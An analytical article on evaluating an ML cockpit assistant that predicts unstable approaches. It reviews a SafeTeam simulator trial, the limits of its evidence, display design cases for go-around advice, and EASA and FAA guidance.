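Observability and predictability largely match the first three of the walkthrough's four questions. Directability requires more than the fourth, because a pilot may know exactly what would make the automation change but have no way to do it. The properties also apply to the pilot from the assistant's side. If a pilot has already selected TOGA, the assistant has to detect that, or it may go on advising the crew to land.

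The guide includes a worked table for an assistant that predicts unstable approaches. According to the table, a false alarm can cause an unnecessary go-around, and a miss can make a risky approach seem safe. The pilot monitoring may also become complacent, for which the suggested remedies are recurrent training and sensible alert limits. The most important row covers false predictions, but its remedy is "To be decided". SafeTeam also acknowledges that the final version of the guide is untested.

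### The approach assistant in a simulator

SafeTeam applied its ideas to several cases. One is a measure of traffic complexity that could help in planning the airspace sectors that controllers handle, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal. SafeTeam's *Human machine collaboration in Drones Risk Assessment* (2025) covers another. Beller, Bjurling and colleagues tested the approach assistant, the case closest to a go-around, with airline pilots (*Human-machine collaboration in destabilised approaches*, 2025).

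An approach counts as stable if the aircraft is at the right speed, on the right path and set up for landing by the time it is 1,000 feet above the airfield. Otherwise the crew has to go around. When the aircraft is 4 nautical miles from the runway, the model predicts whether the approach will be unstable. If it predicts an unstable approach, a yellow STABILIZE appears on the pilot's main screen.

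The developers had trained the model on flights by Airbus A320-family aircraft. On flights held back from training, it detected 53% of the unstable approaches, and 85% of its warnings were correct. But the simulator in Munich represents a Dornier 728, which is lighter and lands more slowly. Before the trial, the team used the Dornier's flight model to replay 88 unstable approaches from an airline whose flights were not in the training data. The assistant detected 21 of them, or 24%. Beller and colleagues couldn't tell whether the change of airline, airport or aircraft was responsible for the drop. To compensate, they added 8 knots to the speed the model received and set the assistant to warn whenever the model's score for "stable" fell below 0.95.

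Five pilots from three airlines then flew approaches to Munich, with the assistant switched on for half of them. Some approaches were ordinary. In others, the controller asked the pilot to hold 150 knots until 4 miles out, or offered a shortcut that joined the final approach about 6 miles from the runway. These requests were meant to keep pilots unsure until 1,000 feet whether they would be stable, because a prediction is useful only when the outcome isn't obvious.

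Eight of the 24 recorded approaches were unstable. The assistant displayed its message twice, once correctly and once on a stable approach, so it missed seven of the eight unstable approaches. With such a small sample, the true detection rate could be anywhere from under 1% to 53%. The replay of 88 approaches is better evidence that the model did worse on the Dornier.

Only one of the eight unstable approaches, the one with the correct warning, ended in a go-around, although the trial's definition required one in all eight. The pilot said the decision was already forming and the assistant helped confirm it. Beller and colleagues conclude that the trial supports a safety benefit, especially in getting pilots to go around when they should. One go-around by a pilot who was already inclined to make it is very weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may turn out to be true.

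### Feeling informed by a blank display

After each run, the pilots rated from 1 to 11 how well they had noticed, understood and foreseen events. The average was 9.6 with the assistant on and 8.2 with it off. The difference was statistically significant, although there were only four pilots.

But the message appeared in only two approaches, so the assistant had shown nothing in nearly all the runs behind the higher average. The pilots may have rated themselves higher simply because they knew a new aid was on. Or they may have taken the blank space as confirmation that all was well, which would be worrying because the assistant missed most of the unstable approaches. A paper walkthrough would probably have exposed this ambiguity beforehand, because a reviewer has to ask whether the blank space means "stable", "no prediction yet" or "not working".

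The SafeTeam project's evaluation guide, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Operations and Performance Monitoring* (2025), gives two tests for a good measure. It should change when the thing it measures changes (sensitivity) and stay the same when only something else changes (selectivity). A self-rating that rises when a mostly silent assistant is switched on may well fail the selectivity test. The guide recommends checking self-ratings against what people did and what the system recorded.

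The trial had the data for such a check, because the pilots also rated how stable each approach had been and the simulator recorded whether it was stable. Beller and colleagues instead compared the pilots' ratings with the model's score and found a weak correlation that was not statistically significant. Even a strong correlation would have been hard to interpret, because a pilot who agreed with the model about an unstable approach would usually have been wrong.

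Average workload was slightly higher with the assistant on (7.9 out of 20) than without it (6.5). The difference was not significant, and Beller and colleagues describe the assistant as workload-neutral, but the study had too few pilots to rule out a real increase.

### Would reasons or a confidence figure help?

The trial recorded the model's scores for "stable" but didn't show them to pilots. The scores ranged from about 0.94 to 0.99. If pilots had seen them as percentages, every approach would have appeared at least 94% likely to be stable, but only 16 of the 24 (67%) were. On seven of the eight unstable approaches, the figure would have been above 95%.

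Developers can correct such a score so that about seven in ten approaches marked 70% are stable. To do this, they need many recorded flights from the same kind of aircraft and operation. The corrected score still wouldn't indicate what a crew should look at.

A list of reasons might help a pilot, depending on the kind of reasons. Along with each score, the model reports the five inputs that influenced it most. In Beller and colleagues' sample output, the air pressure setting comes first, ahead of the airspeed at 4 miles, and the date also appears. The list may accurately describe how the model reached its score, but a pilot can't do anything about the date. A simple program that compares speed, path and flaps with their limits could give a more useful reason, such as "speed high". However, that reason would describe the approach and might have little to do with why the model issued its warning.

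The pilots mostly wanted the second kind. One said that when several things are happening at once, it takes three more seconds to work out which value STABILIZE refers to. He thought a false alarm would be worst at such a moment, because a pilot searching for a fault that isn't there might let something else drift out of limits. Others worried that more detail would clutter the screen.

Three seconds matter because the message comes so late. On a normal 3° slope at 140 knots, an aircraft takes roughly 25 seconds to get from 4 miles out to the 1,000-foot point. One pilot described the message as preparation for a go-around, and another suggested showing it at 6 miles, which would give a crew about 75 seconds. But the 4-mile point had come from earlier research with users, and earlier design discussions had rejected naming the value at fault, so what people ask for in a workshop can differ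 from what they want after flying with the display.

More information can also produce new mistakes. Reitsma (2025), in *Elevated Levels of Automation for Aircraft System & Flight Plan Management*, tested displays that show how faults and weather limit where an aircraft can go. The displays contain no trained model, but they raise the same problem of how to present a conclusion. Across four scenarios, 32 airline pilots made better-informed decisions with the new displays, partly because they no longer had to plot coded weather warnings themselves. But colour-coding the airports and airspace led some pilots to avoid places without fully understanding why.

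SafeTeam's design guide is more favourable to transparency, citing experiments from around 2016 in which people performed better, without a higher workload, when a system revealed more of its reasoning. In autumn 2025 the German Aerospace Center tested 21 commercial pilots in a cockpit simulator to study how much pilots need to know about an AI assistant to trust it sufficiently (DLR, 2025). The assistant helps crews follow controllers' instructions. A better aim for a walkthrough is for operators to trust the assistant less when it is wrong.

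A team could test fairly inexpensively whether explanations help pilots spot the assistant's errors. It would show pilots recorded approaches with the assistant's advice, include an explanation for half of them, and ask whether the advice is correct before revealing what happened. The team should score the answers separately for good and bad advice. If an explanation makes pilots agree more often with both, it has made the assistant more persuasive without helping them spot its errors.

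### The go-around script with an assistant

Suppose the twinjet in the go-around script has an assistant that displays either CONTINUE or GO AROUND from 1,000 feet down. It uses the aircraft's speed, path, flaps and gear, the wind, and the positions of vehicles that transmit them. It only advises and has no effect on the autopilot.

| Case | What happens in the script | Advice | What the crew must be shown |
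|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | A tailwind leaves the aircraft 20 knots too fast at 1,000 ft | GO AROUND | Speed is the reason; the guidance still follows the beams until a pilot selects TOGA |
| Missed hazard | A vehicle without a transponder is on the runway | CONTINUE | The advice doesn't cover vehicles that transmit no position |
| False alarm | Every value is within limits at 700 ft | GO AROUND | Which value the advice depends on, so that a pilot can check it |
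| Late change | Gusts move the score back and forth across the threshold between 400 and 250 ft | CONTINUE, then GO AROUND, then CONTINUE | That the advice changed, and whether the GO AROUND still stands |
| Outside the training data | A fault forces a landing with less flap, faster than any approach in the training data | CONTINUE | That the assistant has no basis for advice here |

Even correct advice can mislead. The pilots in Munich liked having STABILIZE in the middle of the mode display, where they look often. If GO AROUND appeared there, a hurried pilot might take it for a mode and assume the climb had been set up. The reviewers should record that as an issue, then try moving the message or rewording it so that pilots can't mistake it for a mode.

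In the missed-hazard case, the display looks the same as on a normal approach, so the crew can't detect the error however closely they watch the screen. The designers can still narrow the advice. CONTINUE sounds like a judgement on the whole landing, while "speed and path OK" leaves the controller and pilots to check the runway themselves. The case is realistic, since the fire trucks at LaGuardia had no transponders.

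The airline's policy determines what the crew needs in a false alarm. If GO AROUND is binding, the crew can obey at once and learn the reason later, but every false alarm leads to a go-around with all its risks. If the crew may overrule the advice, they need the reason within a second or two. A team can't judge whether the display is adequate until it has settled which policy applies.

The obvious repair for the late change is to keep GO AROUND on the screen once it has appeared. This stops the advice from flickering, but it also means a single gust can end a good approach. The designers could instead stop the advice at 300 feet. An aircraft descending at 700 feet a minute is then about 25 seconds from the ground, and a CONTINUE left over from 301 feet would look current the whole way down. The display therefore has to show that the advice has ended. It also has to clear when a pilot selects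 TOGA, because a CONTINUE that reappears during the climb could lead a crew to resume the approach.

The last case is the hardest to build. A separate check can compare each input with the range in the training data and replace the advice with NO ADVICE and a reason, such as "flap setting". But each value might be ordinary on its own while the combination is new to the model, which is easy to miss. In the Munich trial, for example, adding 8 knots made the Dornier's speed look like an Airbus's, but the aircraft was still lighter, and nothing on the screen showed pilots that the model had been trained on a different aircraft type.

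The reviewers shouldn't know which case they are in. At each step they look at the display and write down whether they would follow the advice and what could make it wrong. If they give the same answers for a missed hazard as for a normal approach, the display has to change or the crew needs another source of information. When pilots are tested in a simulator, the assistant should give correct advice in most runs, as with any other off-nominal test. Evaluators can measure awareness as they would for any other display, and also ask whether the assistant is right.

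### What regulators ask for

A 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates systems that assist people from those that work with them as a team, and puts more advanced automation in a third level. An assistant that recommends a go-around and leaves the decision to the crew would normally fall in the first level. EASA asks developers to work out what explanation each user needs, in how much detail, and when, given the time available. It also asks them to monitor whether the inputs stay within the conditions the system was designed for, as in the NO ADVICE case. The paper is guidance rather than law. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI in aviation.

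The US position, set out in the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, is more general. The roadmap distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use, and favours starting with low-risk applications. It also calls for treating AI as a tool rather than personifying it. This fits poorly with the European language of teaming, but the practical difference may be small, since a tool's user also needs to know when it is unreliable.

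For equipment in an airliner's cockpit, 25.1302 still requires behaviour that is predictable and unambiguous. A manufacturer can't promise that for every piece of advice from a trained model, but it could promise that the display will always show a reason, mark expired advice, and indicate when the model is outside its range. The manufacturer would have to negotiate with the FAA over whether this counts as predictable behaviour, and a walkthrough of the five cases would be useful evidence.

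### Five cases and millions of approaches

A sceptic can fairly say that five scripted cases reveal almost nothing about a model that will handle millions of approaches. A team would need to test the model on about 3,000 hazardous approaches, with no misses, to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one hazard in 1,000. The reviewers also chose the errors themselves, so they can't learn from the walkthrough which errors the model makes.

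The share of an assistant's warnings that are correct depends on how common the problem is at each airline. The approach assistant's warnings were correct 85% of the time in data where about one approach in ten was unstable, judging by its other reported figures. At an airline with 30 unstable approaches in 1,000, the same error rates would produce about 16 correct warnings and 10 false ones, so only 62% would be correct. Pilots there would have good reason to trust the warnings less, but they couldn't learn this from a walkthrough.

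A walkthrough tests the information people receive, and they can face far fewer different situations than the model has possible inputs. A crew that sees CONTINUE with a vehicle on the runway has the same problem whatever went wrong inside the model. The SafeTeam work shows the value of both kinds of test, because each found problems the other could not have. Replaying 88 approaches showed that the model missed three-quarters of them, and pilots in the simulator found that the message came too late and didn't say what to fix.

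This reply holds only if each kind of test uses the other's results. The script should include errors found in large-scale testing, especially ones that cluster at a particular airport or in a particular wind. The walkthrough also produces claims that need testing at scale. If the reviewers pass a display because it gives "speed high" as the reason for a warning, somebody has to check thousands of warnings to see how often the speed was actually high.
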